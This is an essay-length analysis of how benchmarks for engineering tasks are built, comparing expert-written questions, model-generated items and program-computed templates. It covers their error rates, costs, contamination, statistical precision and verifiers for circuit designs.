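The usual way to get hard questions is to remove those that leading models can answer, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This also keeps nearly every question with a wrong reference answer, because a model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong answers, and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter, which removes questions that models solve, keeps 19 of the 95 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones. Filtering alone raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

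The published audits found even more flaws than that. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists, several models and a team at Alibaba check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 (27%) as released, revised 1,143 (46%) and left 689 (28%) as uncertain. A revision could correct the question or the worked solution as well as the answer, so the 46% is not the rate of wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer was wrong. These gains imply that about a quarter of the questions had such an error, if scores on the other items barely changed.

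Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, assigned physicists to questions in their own subfields. Of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, they checked only those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed at every attempt, and excluded 86 as flawed. At least 43% of the set was therefore flawed, since they did not check the questions the model had passed. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter theory questions written by specialists, they repaired 29 questions and excluded one, or 60% in total.

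GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% on the physics questions and from 61% to 87% on CMT-Benchmark. The physics score rose because the auditors removed questions the model had failed, which were the only ones they had checked for flaws. The model answered about 96 of the original 202 questions correctly and about 91 of the 116 that remained. CMT-Benchmark kept 49 of its 50 questions, so the rise there is better evidence that faulty questions had hidden the model's ability.

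Secret answers are harder for outsiders to check, as with NVIDIA's CVDP. Esposito and Zhang recommend hiding the live questions while publishing how experts wrote and checked them. CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, withholds its official solutions, so Ansari and colleagues had to derive their own. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32% on 70 challenges. On 56 of them, with the wording unchanged, it scored 83% under the team's solutions and grading. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but outsiders cannot establish exactly what went wrong without the official solutions.

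Error rates are much lower on some older tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and reviewed those that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two questions with the wrong answer marked as correct, both in the high-school exam. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Teachers have probably corrected many mistakes in exams they have used for years because students complained, while a new question at the edge of a field may have had only two or three readers.

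These findings weaken the central claim of the benchmark ceiling argument, because the items said to be the most informative are also the most likely to be broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) makes the same point about a benchmark that tests agents at the command line. According to *Jais 3*, the benchmark's builders revised 28 of its 89 tasks for a later version. When every agent fails a task, the cause may be the skill under test, but it may also be missing information, the software environment or the verifier, so the failure is weak evidence about the agents until someone identifies the cause.

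Defenders of expert authorship can fairly reply that experts found most of these errors. Models helped to pick out suspicious questions, but in both audits of Humanity's Last Exam people made the final decisions. Better procedures can also catch mistakes earlier. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required workshop contributors to write questions that at most three of five models answered correctly, with a full solution to each. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the question. Contributors could then see one another's questions and solutions, a model reviewed every submission, and the authors rechecked any question that no model had solved. These steps add to the hours per item, which makes expert authorship more expensive.

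### Familiar questions and unrepresentative ones

Expert-written material is often already public. *BenchMarker* found that questions from educators' exams were better written than others but more often contaminated, since many appear online as flashcards or on tutoring sites. MMCircuitEval's textbook and question-bank items carry the same risk. Zhao and colleagues, whose benchmark was reviewed by experts, say that their model-generated questions overlap very little with training data, which supports using synthetic items.

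Original questions reduce the risk that a model has seen the relevant material in training, but they don't remove it. In one set-up of DesignQA's definition part, GPT-4o had to name highlighted car components without any text from the rulebook. It scored 0.69 out of 1 on components that the rulebook formally defines and 0.47 on those it only mentions several times. The CAD images were new, but other teams' cars have the same kinds of parts, and Doris and colleagues suspect that the models had seen labelled pictures of the defined components online.

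Hard questions can also be a poor sample of engineering work. The Humanity's Last Exam team, quoted in a University of Sydney article (2026), concedes that high accuracy on the benchmark would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently. MMCircuitEval excludes questions whose answer is a drawing, such as a sketch of a chip layout, although producing layouts is a central part of the back-end design it covers. EngDesign's mix of fields reflects who contributed to it, with 18 tasks each in control and signal processing but only five in analog chip design.

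Real work also includes easy steps that have to be done correctly every time. Doris and colleagues call looking up a rule trivial but critical, because a compliance check that uses the wrong rule is worthless. GPT-4o with the full rulebook scored 0.885 on DesignQA's retrieval questions, often losing points by quoting a neighbouring rule. Once every leading model answers such questions correctly, they no longer separate one model from another, so they have almost no value under the benchmark ceiling formula. These questions, which a script can write, would still be useful to an engineering firm deciding whether to trust a model with its compliance checks.

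## The case for letting models write the tasks

The script behind DesignQA could turn a rulebook into lookup questions, but people first had to decide that looking up rules was worth testing. A language model can take over some of that work too, because it can propose new kinds of problems as well as new numbers for old ones. The best-known method, Self-Instruct, was designed to produce training data rather than a test, which limits how far its results carry over to benchmarks.

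### How Self-Instruct works

Teaching a model to follow instructions used to require large sets of human-written examples. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own examples. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and put them in a pool. Each round then has five steps.

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that the model wrote in earlier rounds. It numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". The model continues the list.
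2. The model decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one whose answer comes from a small set of labels. The prompt includes 31 sorted examples to guide it.
3. The model writes one or more examples for each instruction. For most tasks it writes the input first and then the output. For classification tasks it lists the labels first and writes an input to fit each one. Without this reversal the inputs leaned towards one label: asked for sentences to check for grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct ones.
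4. A program filters the results. It rejects an instruction whose text overlap with any instruction in the pool reaches 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also rejects instructions that are too long or too short, or that contain words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because GPT-3 could handle only text. Among the examples, it drops exact duplicates, outputs that merely repeat the input, and cases where the same input has two different outputs.
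5. The surviving tasks join the pool, and the next round begins.

The overlap measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. In its usual form the score is

```
2 × L / (a + b)
```

where L is the length of that sequence and a and b are the lengths of the two texts.

The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples for about $600 in model charges. Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on this data and tested it on 119 unseen language tasks. Its score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-labelled data and private user data, scored 40.8.

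The examples themselves, however, were often flawed. One of the paper's authors checked 200 of them and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, and 58% of the outputs were correct. All three parts were sound in 54% of the examples. In one bad example, the instruction is to find which of six job candidates has the highest salary, the input gives five unlabeled numbers for each candidate, and the output is "Highest salary".

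Wang and colleagues argue that such errors do little harm in training, since most flawed examples still have the right format or are partly correct. The same errors would do more harm in a benchmark, because if these outputs were used as the answer key, about 42% of the reference answers would be wrong.

*Self-Instruct* used 252 new handwritten tasks, rather than generated ones, for its main test of usefulness. The tasks covered subjects such as email and programming, and two of the people who wrote them graded every reply on a four-level scale. The researchers explained that ordinary crowdworkers couldn't judge many of the answers, such as a program or a translation from formal logic. The paper is therefore good evidence that generated tasks can train a model, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they can also be used for testing.

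One of its experiments did point towards better tests. Wang and colleagues kept the generated instructions and inputs but had a stronger model rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 trained on the revised set did 10 percentage points better on the 252 hand-written tasks. Evidently, many of the generated questions were worth asking but their original answers were weak.

### A low-pass filter goes through one round

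Suppose the pool contains this seed: "Find the cutoff frequency of a first-order low-pass filter made of one resistor and one capacitor." A low-pass filter lets low frequencies through and weakens high ones, and the cutoff is the frequency at which the output power is half its low-frequency value. The worked example has a resistance R of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance C of 100 nanofarads, so the answer is 1/(2πRC), or 1,592 hertz.

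The model's prompt contains this instruction and seven others, and the model writes a new one: "Choose the resistor that gives an RC filter the requested cutoff frequency." It generates a 10-nanofarad capacitor and a cutoff of 5,000 hertz as the input. The correct resistance is 1/(2πfC), where f is the cutoff frequency and C is the capacitance, or 3,183 ohms. The model answers 20,000 ohms because it left out the 2π, a mistake engineering students also make when they confuse hertz with radians per second.

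The fourth step doesn't stop this, because the new instruction overlaps with the seed by only 0.21, its length is normal, and its output doesn't repeat its input. If the model produced the same input again with the answer 3,183, the program would detect the conflict and drop the examples, but it couldn't determine which answer is right. The wrong number wouldn't spread, though a badly worded instruction could, because later prompts reuse instructions from the pool and not their answers.

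If the model only changes "low-pass" to "high-pass" in the seed question, 15 of the 16 words still match, so the overlap is 0.94 and the program rejects the new version. Nothing is lost, because the same formula answers both questions. But if the pool contains "Find the total resistance of two resistors connected in series", the program will also reject the version that ends "in parallel", which needs a different formula. It will also reject any request to draw a graph of the filter's gain, and it will accept the seed question a second time if the model completely rewords it.

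Self-Instruct's filters compare wording to keep the tasks varied, so they don't check the physics of a circuit question. That check requires a calculation or a knowledgeable reader.

### What later pipelines add

Pipelines for building tests keep the basic loop of writing and filtering, but they give the model more direction and check its work more thoroughly.

One way to direct the model is to give it a fixed grid of topics. In an early version, *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the model writes instructions for each topic on a list with duplicates removed. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed structure in *Task-Aware LLM Routing*. They had no real queries for training their router, a program that sends each query to whichever model offers the best balance of quality and price. GPT-4.1 started from six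 subject areas and built a tree of 10 areas, 103 subcategories and 447 difficulty levels, then wrote 40 question-and-answer pairs for each level. The number of distinct pairs kept rising almost in a straight line when the prompt specified the difficulty level, but repeats accumulated and growth slowed when it named only the subject area.

The strongest argument for letting models write the tasks may be the breadth of what they produce. Liu, Zou and colleagues report that three PhD-level researchers, after several attempts, could not produce a comparably diverse list of task types even in their own fields. The paper includes no measurements of this, but the claim is believable because few engineers know analog design, radio and motor control equally well.

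Models don't always write tasks at the difficulty requested. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) generated 3,808 records of software agents calling a series of tools, in six workflow shapes and three difficulty levels. They raised the difficulty by making the request vaguer without changing the correct sequence of calls. Their checks confirmed the step from easy to medium for only 58.1% of records, compared with 93.9% for the step from medium to hard. Most of the "medium" requests that failed the check were closer to paraphrases of the easy ones.

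Verma and colleagues still had good reasons to generate their data. Logs from real companies rarely come with a certified correct answer, they cover only the situations that arose, and they depend on private internal tools. Circuit designs inside chip companies have the same problems.

Source documents give the model facts that it may not know. *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) describes TeleQnA, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from telecommunications research and standards. One model wrote the questions and answers, another validated them, and people checked the grammar and removed duplicates, so technical accuracy depended largely on the second model. *YourBench* (2025) builds tests from a user's own documents, prompting a model to summarise each one and ignore leftover web clutter. Documents partly answer Heiner's objection that a test needs knowledge from outside the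 models, because a new standard or datasheet provides such knowledge.

Builders can also have a model write the parts of an item separately. In a multiple-choice version of the filter question, one step would produce the question and the correct answer, 3,183 ohms, and another would produce wrong options, each based on a specific mistake. Leaving out the 2π gives 20,000 ohms, and misreading the capacitor as 100 nanofarads gives 318. If the model writes everything at once, the wrong options are less likely to reflect real errors, and one may accidentally be correct.

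### Checks that can reject a wrong answer

*TeleMath* (Colle, Sana and colleagues, 2025) describes the engineering pipeline closest to the filter example. The paper calls it "prohibitively expensive" to have experts write hundreds of telecommunications problems with full solutions, so ten experts wrote 50 instead and numbered the steps of each solution. A model broke these problems into smaller ones, and a second model wrote a short Python program to solve each small problem that had a numerical answer. The pipeline ran each program on the original values and discarded it if the result didn't match the expected answer. This check would have caught the missing 2π, because a program that omitted it would return 10,000 hertz for the seed filter instead of 1,592.

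For each program that passed, a model proposed realistic new values, and the program computed the new answer. Further checks removed implausible numbers and compared each reworded question with its original. The result was 500 questions.

The comparison with the expert's answer covers only one set of values, so a program can pass it and still be wrong for others. For example, a voltage-divider solution that mixes up the two resistors will pass if they have equal resistance. The 500 questions are also less varied than 500 separate problems would be, since they come from only 50 problems, an average of ten each. If results within each group of ten were correlated at 0.2, the value assumed earlier for questions about the same diagram, the set would be as informative as about 180 independent questions.

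*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses tools instead of an expert's solution to check answers to questions about images. It rebuilds MMBench, a multiple-choice test, from images posted online within the previous year. Two models propose questions for each image, and the pipeline keeps the better one. Each question has a plan for finding the answer, with steps such as locating objects or reading text. Image-analysis tools carry out the plan and report their findings in words. Another language model, which isn't given the image, works out an answer from those findings, and the pipeline accepts the question only if that answer matches the one being checked.

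People checked the items for a random 10% of the images in each task three times and found 96.06% of the answers correct. One mistake involved toy cars arranged in a tilted grid. The tools identified the cars and their colours correctly, but the final model mistook a row for a diagonal. Schematics are open to the same kind of error, since the tools could identify every component and the final model could still misread how they connect.

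The 96% figure covers only the final answers, not the plans behind them. In two of the sample items Liu, Zhao and colleagues print, the plan ends with option B but the answer key gives A or D, probably because the pipeline reordered the options after writing the plan.

Agreement between an item's writer and its judge is weaker evidence when both are the same model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all 1,342 items and answers in the synthetic test set of *AgentAtlas* (2026), which evaluates software agents. Two judges then decided whether to keep, revise or discard each item, and one of them was also Opus 4.7. A model that leaves out a necessary 2π when writing an answer will probably miss the error when judging it.

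A test also needs tasks that are hard but possible. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) started from the kinds of workflows that customers of the software company Zapier had found difficult to automate. Three leading models turned these into tasks across email, calendars, spreadsheets and other applications. Where tasks were too easy, the builders added irrelevant records, misleadingly similar names, and company rules that override one another. When the benchmark was released in April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks. Models can therefore help to write tasks that models of the same generation mostly fail, which weakens the argument that generated tests are limited by the abilities of the models that write them.

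Scores that low could also mean the tasks are broken. Shepard and Salimans checked for this with hint sheets that name the functions to call but don't give the values to enter. With the hints, even small models scored roughly 80% to 100%, so most of the tasks are solvable. A hint could still hide a flaw by supplying information the task should have included, and Shepard and Salimans manually inspected only samples of the tasks.

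*FinInteract* (2026), a test of ambiguous financial questions, includes a similar check. Every model in the full evaluation failed the same 79 of the 173 questions when it had to ask for clarification, but 96% of those were solvable once a model received the intended meaning.

### Prices per item

The published prices are low enough to change what builders can afford. Liu, Zhao and colleagues produced about 5,900 items in one to two hours for about $30. Liu, Zou and colleagues paid $14.34 for their 17,880 pairs. *OKBench* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns the previous day's news into a fresh test. One run of 2,350 questions cost $2.48 to write and $1.73 to validate.

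Each finished task costs more when the pipeline does more work on each candidate or rejects more candidates. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports API charges, including those for verification and repair, for tests in finance and machine learning. *EnactToM* (2026) tests whether simulated agents can reason about what other agents know. Each attempt to generate a task costs 74 cents, but the pipeline makes about 13 attempts for every task it keeps.

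| Source | Items | Model charges | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zou and colleagues | 17,880 short question-and-answer pairs | $14.34 | 0.08 cents |
| *OKBench* | 2,350 news questions | $4.21 | 0.18 cents |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | about 5,900 image questions | about $30 | 0.5 cents |
| Wang and colleagues | 82,439 training examples | about $600 | 0.7 cents |
| *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* | 970 machine-learning questions | $284.13 | 29 cents |
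| *EnactToM* | one task, counting rejected attempts | $9.70 | $9.70 |

The most expensive item in the table costs about 12,000 times as much as the cheapest, so a price per generated item is of little use without a description of the item. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 87 tokens for each pair in the routing study, enough for a short question and answer but not for a circuit with a worked solution. None of the tests covers engineering. An amplifier task with a simulation behind it would probably cost closer to what an *EnactToM* task does than what a routing pair does.

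Rejection rates differ just as widely. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation*, 213 of the 220 personal finance candidates passed verification, five of them after repairs, and the pipeline then removed 14 near duplicates. *EnactToM* rejects about twelve of every thirteen attempts. A high pass rate may mean that the generator is capable or that the check is lenient, and only an independent audit can show which.

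Once a pipeline has a verified problem, variations cost almost nothing. *A2RBench* (2026), a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, reports a cost of 19 cents for each verified starting puzzle and half a cent for each variation. It estimates that a comparable hand-designed puzzle costs $25 to $50.

In the routing study, Liu, Zou and colleagues estimate that human labour would have cost more than $6,000, allowing 15 minutes for each hard pair, 3 for a medium one and 1 for an easy one. Their figures come to 1,581 hours and about $5,930. The larger problem is that they assume a wage of $30 for an eight-hour day, or $3.75 an hour. GPQA's experts earned almost $100 an hour, and at that rate the same hours would cost about $158,000.

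So the estimate understates what engineers would charge by a factor of about 27. But the pairs cover subjects such as commonsense knowledge and creative writing, so $14.34 does not necessarily buy $158,000 worth of engineering problems. Some answers are also wrong. In samples from three subject areas, 94.5% of the answers to hard questions were correct. Liu, Zou and colleagues did not check every pair. They say a router can tolerate the errors because it learns how models perform on a whole type of task, not on single questions. Errors matter more in a benchmark because it scores single questions.

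Because synthetic items are cheap, a test can include more of them, which makes its scores more precise. A test of 5,900 items has a margin of error of at most about 1.3 points, and having experts write that many would cost over $3 million. But adding items doesn't correct a faulty answer key. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 96% whatever the size of the test.

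Low prices also make tests easy to replace, which helps against contamination. A builder who can produce a new version for $30 doesn't need to keep the old one secret for years. Liu, Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing a model's confidence on original questions with its confidence on paraphrases. The average gap was 0.0118 on the old MMBench and 0.0060 on the new version, a drop one would expect from recent images and new questions. They tested one small model and describe the evidence as indirect.

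### What the prices leave out

Nearly all these figures are charges for running models. They omit the salaries of the people who designed the pipeline, wrote and revised its prompts, and read the early failures. If that work took one engineer a month, or 160 hours at $100 an hour, it would add $16,000. That is $2.71 for each of 5,900 items, more than 500 times the model charge. Spread over twelve monthly updates of the same size, it falls to 23 cents an item, so generation makes the most economic sense for tests that builders intend to update often.

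The starting material also costs money. MMBench-Live took its list of 20 visual skills, its question format and its sample questions from an existing human-designed benchmark. TeleMath needed 50 problems from experts. If each problem took six expert hours, as assumed earlier, the 50 would cost $30,000, or $60 for each of the 500 final questions. That is a tenth of the price of writing every question by hand, but about 75,000 times the price of a routing pair.

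Review is usually the largest cost left out. Three checks of 10% of MMBench-Live come to roughly 1,770 items. At one minute per item, this would cost about $700 even at *ORCA*'s rate of $24 an hour, over twenty times the cost of the update itself. Most people can answer a question about toy cars in a minute, but an engineer needs far longer to confirm the bias current of an amplifier.

For a builder who wants every item checked, the cost per kept item is roughly

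```
(m + r × p) / s
```

where m is the model charge for each candidate that reaches an engineer, r is the hours of review it needs, p is the hourly pay and s is the share that passes. With a charge of 50 cents, ten minutes of review at $100 an hour and a pass rate of 80%, each kept item costs about $21. With two hours of review, it costs about $251. The first figure is about 4% of the assumed $600 for an expert-written item and the second is 42%. Making the model free would lower either one by only 63 cents.

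## The case for computing tasks and answers with programs

Checking one program and then trusting its output would cost far less than having engineers review every synthetic item. Engineering suits this approach better than most subjects because a program can answer questions with the same equations an engineer uses. TeleMath partly adopted this approach by having a model write a short program for each of its small problems. Other benchmark builders start with the program and use it to generate both the question and the answer.

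### From one netlist to three items

A template can start as a netlist with placeholders instead of values. This one is the voltage divider with a capacitor across its output, which makes it a low-pass filter:

```
Loaded low-pass filter
V1 in 0 AC 1
R1 in out {R1}
R2 out 0 {R2}
C1 out 0 {C}
.end
```

The current that reaches the node "out" through R1 must equal the current that leaves it through R2 and the capacitor. Engineers write a capacitor's current as s × C times its voltage, where s is 2πf multiplied by the square root of −1, and f is the frequency. With Vin for the input voltage and V for the output, the node equation is

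```
(Vin − V)/R1 = V/R2 + s × C × V
```

Solving it for V/Vin gives the transfer function, the ratio of output to input at any frequency:

```
V/Vin = R2 / (R1 + R2 + s × R1 × R2 × C)
```

At zero frequency the last term disappears, leaving R2/(R1 + R2), as in the plain divider. The cutoff frequency is (R1 + R2)/(2π × R1 × R2 × C). A program can now choose values, insert them into the question and calculate the answer.

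| R1 | R2 | C | Correct cutoff | Cutoff if the solver ignores R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ohms | 2,000 ohms | 100 nanofarads | 2,387 Hz | 1,592 Hz |
| 4,700 ohms | 10,000 ohms | 10 nanofarads | 4,978 Hz | 3,386 Hz |
| 1,000 ohms | 1,000,000 ohms | 100 nanofarads | 1,593 Hz | 1,592 Hz |

The last column shows what happens if a model overlooks R2 and uses the formula for a filter with one resistor. On the first two items, the resulting answer is wrong by about a third. On the last item, R2 is so large that it carries almost no current, so the mistake changes the answer by only 0.1% and most scoring rules would accept the result. The template's author has to exclude such values, which takes some understanding of the circuit.

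A simulator can compute the answer a second way, by sweeping the frequency and finding where the output power has halved. If the author had left R2 out of the formula, the simulated result would differ from the formula's on the first item. This is a better check than comparing two language models' answers, because algebra and numerical simulation seldom go wrong in the same way. But the formula and the simulation both start from the same netlist, so comparing them would not reveal that the schematic in the question shows a different circuit.

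### Why 510 items are worth about 160

For CIRCUIT, Skelic and colleagues adapted 102 problems, 93 of them with diagrams, into templates with five versions each that differ only in their numbers. Their metric, pass@k/n, is the share of templates on which a model answers at least k of the n versions correctly. In early 2025, GPT-4o answered 48.0% of individual questions correctly. It got at least three of the five versions right on 47.1% of the templates, but at least four on only 37.3% and all five on 27.5%.

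Two of the researchers also graded some of GPT-4o's replies by hand and failed any reply that contained an error. The largest group they graded came from the 79 templates with netlists.

| GPT-4o on 79 templates | Automatic grading | Human grading |
|---|---|---|
| Single items correct | 42.5% | 36.5% |
| At least 3 of 5 versions correct | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 29.1% | 27.9% |
| All 5 | 21.5% | 17.7% |

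Even when a model had to get all five versions of a template right, the program passed more templates than the human graders, 17 of the 79 at that level compared with 14. A model can therefore get five different numbers right and still make a mistake in the working. Misunderstandings of how the components connect appeared in 36% of these replies, and mathematical errors in 7%.

CIRCUIT's fixed tolerance of 0.001 is also too loose for small answers and too strict for large ones. If the correct answer is a current of 0.0005 amperes, a reply of zero passes. On the first filter item, a model would have to answer 2,387.324 hertz, correct to seven digits. A tolerance set as a percentage of the answer avoids both problems.

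The five versions of a problem are also poor substitutes for five different problems. The correction for related questions, applied earlier to Enginuity's diagrams, gives an effective number of items:

```
510 / (1 + 4r)
```

Here r is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same problem. The test is as informative as 510 independent items if r is 0, 170 if r is 0.5, and 102 if r is 1. GPT-4o's published pass rates determine how many templates had three, four or five correct versions, which puts its r between about 0.53 and 0.60. For GPT-4o, CIRCUIT was therefore about as informative as 150 to 163 independent items, and the margin of error on the model's 48% score is nearly 8 points, rather than the 4.3 points it would be with 510 independent items.

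Adding more values to the same templates hardly improves precision, so more precision has to come from new templates. With 100 versions of each problem, CIRCUIT would have 10,200 items, but at r = 0.5 they would give only as much precision as 202 independent items, and no number of versions could raise that above 204.

At r = 0.5 and five versions each, a builder needs 120 templates to match 200 independent items. If a template takes six hours, as assumed earlier for an expert-written item, the set costs $72,000 instead of $120,000. The saving disappears if a template takes ten hours, which is plausible because the author must also program the answer and choose safe ranges. The builder would still gain an unlimited supply of fresh numbers and could measure consistency, which isn't possible with only one version of each problem.

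### Generating the circuit as well as the numbers

If a program generated new circuits, people would not have to write each template. *CircuitSense*, by Akbari, Gao and colleagues (2025), describes two such programs. They produced 5,020 of the benchmark's 8,006 problems, and most of the others came from textbooks and university courses.

The first generator draws schematics by placing components along the edges of a randomly sized grid. It chooses from 18 component types, including resistors, capacitors, sources and idealised amplifiers. It rejects layouts with loose ends and keeps exactly one voltage source in each circuit. It then converts the drawing to a netlist and confirms that the circuit simulates. Finally, it uses the program Lcapy to solve the node equations with symbols instead of numbers, as in the filter example, so every schematic comes with an exact formula.

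The second generator works one level up, with block diagrams, in which each block stands for a whole subsystem and its transfer function. It arranges blocks in a row and adds random paths that feed signals back or forward. In the simplest case, a signal X enters block G, and the output Y returns through block H and is subtracted from the input. Then Y = G × (X − H × Y), so Y/X = G/(1 + G × H). Diagrams with several loops need Mason's gain formula:

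```
Y/X = (P1 × Δ1 + P2 × Δ2 + ...) / Δ
```

Each P is the product of the blocks along one route from input to output. To get Δ, the program starts from 1, subtracts the product around every loop, adds the products of all pairs of loops that don't touch each other, and continues with larger groups of such loops, alternating signs. It calculates each numbered Δ the same way, using only the loops that don't touch the corresponding route. In the simple case, the only route is G and the only loop product is −G × H, so Δ is 1 + G × H and Δ1 is 1.

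Formulas are harder to grade than numbers because the same function can be written in different ways, such as 1/(R × C × s + 1) and (1/(R × C))/(s + 1/(R × C)). Akbari and colleagues subtract one formula from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. If the algebra becomes too complex, they compare the two formulas at 100 random frequencies.

Akbari and colleagues tested eight models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, scored 70.3% on open-ended textbook problems and 19.1% on the synthetic ones, where no other model exceeded 6.3%. They conclude that models rely on patterns remembered from textbooks. That may partly explain the gap, but the synthetic problems also require a complete formula, while many textbook problems require a number or a short answer, which a language model graded.

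The results by circuit type are also odd. Gemini scored 3.5% on synthetic resistor networks, the simplest type, but 38.0% on circuits with controlled sources, which students learn later. It scored 77% on textbook resistor problems. Random grids may produce networks that no engineer would draw, or the pictures or grading may be faulty. A few engineers could settle which it is by solving a sample of the items from the pictures alone.

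Symbolic algebra also limits circuit size. Akbari and colleagues stop at 12 to 15 components because deriving the formula for a larger circuit takes too much computation. Their generators cover transfer functions and node equations but not topics such as noise, so people wrote all of the benchmark's noise problems.

### Recording the steps of a solution

CIRCUIT's human graders found mistakes behind correct numbers, but reading the working of every reply is expensive. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) automates part of that reading. Experts wrote each of its 150 templates as a Python program that picks values, writes the question and calculates the answer, recording every intermediate quantity. Fifteen versions of each template give 2,250 problems across chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. The electrical problems cover fields and signals but not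 circuit analysis, though the same method would work there. For the first filter item, a program would record the parallel resistance of R1 and R2 (667 ohms) and its product with the capacitance (66.7 microseconds) before calculating the cutoff.

The scoring program searches each reply for the recorded values and accepts numbers within 0.5% of them. An LLM judge rules on the values the program can't find, which are 11% to 24% of the total, depending on the model. Another check recalculates the arithmetic shown in the reply.

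In the current version of the paper, which tests eleven models, the five best get between 97% and 99% of the final answers right, and only three of the ten pairs among them differ by more than chance would explain. For one model, 23% of the correct answers included a written calculation that didn't follow from its own numbers. Wrong answers from the four weakest models still contained about half of the correct intermediate values, but a test that scores only final answers treats them the same as replies with nothing correct.

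This method compares only numbers, so it can miss errors in reasoning. Gull and colleagues took 60 sound solutions and misstated a rule or criterion in each without changing any number. The automatic checks caught none of the 60, and four LLM judges recognised at most about a third. The program can also withhold credit from a valid solution that takes a different route and never calculates one of the recorded values. The recorded steps are useful for finding replies that somebody should read, but they can't establish that a model's reasoning is sound.

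EngTrace also confirms that related items can make a benchmark look more precise than it is. A statistical test distinguished 45 of the 55 pairs of models when it treated all 2,250 problems as independent. When the test used templates as the unit instead, the number fell to 36, or 29 if partly correct answers counted as wrong.

In 92 of the 150 templates, the fifteen versions differ in the method they require as well as in their numbers. In one, the task is to find the average time until a pumping station fails. If the program puts three pumps in series, the station stops when any pump fails, so the solver adds the failure rates and inverts the sum. If it puts two identical pumps in parallel, the station runs until both have failed, and the answer is one and a half times the average life of a single pump. Varying the method should make the versions less alike than CIRCUIT's, and so more informative,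 but the template's author also has to get more than one solution right.

### Verifiers for circuit boards

For design tasks, the program has to evaluate any design the model submits, as EngDesign's scripts do. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this for circuit boards, each with different pass criteria.

*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) collects 300 board designs from open-source projects and 2,914 datasheets for the parts. A model receives the datasheets for a board's components and a description of what the board should do. The model divides the board into modules, assigns components to them, connects the pins within each module and merges everything into one netlist.

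The verifier first checks the connections against rules written for that task. For example, a sensor's data line must reach a microcontroller pin that uses the same protocol, and no pin can do two jobs at once. The verifier then simulates the circuit and checks that the voltage or current at each test point stays within set limits.

Averaged over six models, 71.8% of the connection checks and 58.7% of the simulation checks passed. A much smaller share of boards passed every check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate, 8.15%, and the other five models were between 4.4% and 6.6%. Such a drop is normal when one error makes the whole design fail. If a board had ten independent checks and a model had a 78% chance of passing each, about Claude's average for connections, all ten would pass only 8% of the time.

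The verifier may have rejected some sound boards. Qiu and colleagues concede that they can't write a single rule that covers every valid way to design a circuit, so an unusual design may fail even if it works. They also write that most models did better in simulation than on the connection rules, but their figures show that all six did worse. Until engineers examine a sample of the rejected boards, the 8.15% is best read as the share that passed this verifier.

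In *PCBSchemaGen*, Zou, Han and colleagues (2026) object to simulation for a different reason. A simulator takes the netlist as given, so it can't tell whether the designer chose a suitable chip or used the right pin on its package. Their verifier checks these things without a simulation or a reference design. It gets its rules from datasheets, which it uses to give every pin one of 32 roles, such as supply, ground or logic input. It then represents the schematic as a graph of components and connections and applies five kinds of check:

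- Power must reach the chips, and no supply may connect directly to ground.
- Pins that share a connection must have compatible roles.
- Each type of chip needs its usual supporting parts, such as capacitors that steady its supply.
- Common arrangements, such as the pair of switches in a power converter, must match a known pattern.
- High-power circuits must follow extra rules, such as a resistor between a driver chip and the transistor it switches.

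On easy tasks, the basic electrical check alone would have passed 98.3% of the designs, while the full verifier, which includes the later checks, passed 88.1%.

Zou and colleagues tested models on 62 tasks they wrote and 165 drawn from public schematics. GPT-5.4 passed 94.0% of the first set and 79.3% of the second. These scores aren't comparable with HWE-Bench's, because the verifier reported the faulty pins to the model and allowed up to three revisions. The eleven models tested on the first set passed an average of 39.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 65.6% with revisions.

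They also measured how often the verifier is wrong. A senior board designer who had no part in building it judged 300 designs without seeing its results. The designer found 10 of the 150 accepted designs faulty (6.7%) and 4 of the 150 rejected designs acceptable (2.7%). If those rates held for GPT-5.4 on the first set, its true score would be about 88% instead of 94%. The audit relied on one person's judgment, and with only 150 accepted designs in the sample, the true share of accepted designs that are faulty could plausibly be from 4% to 12%.

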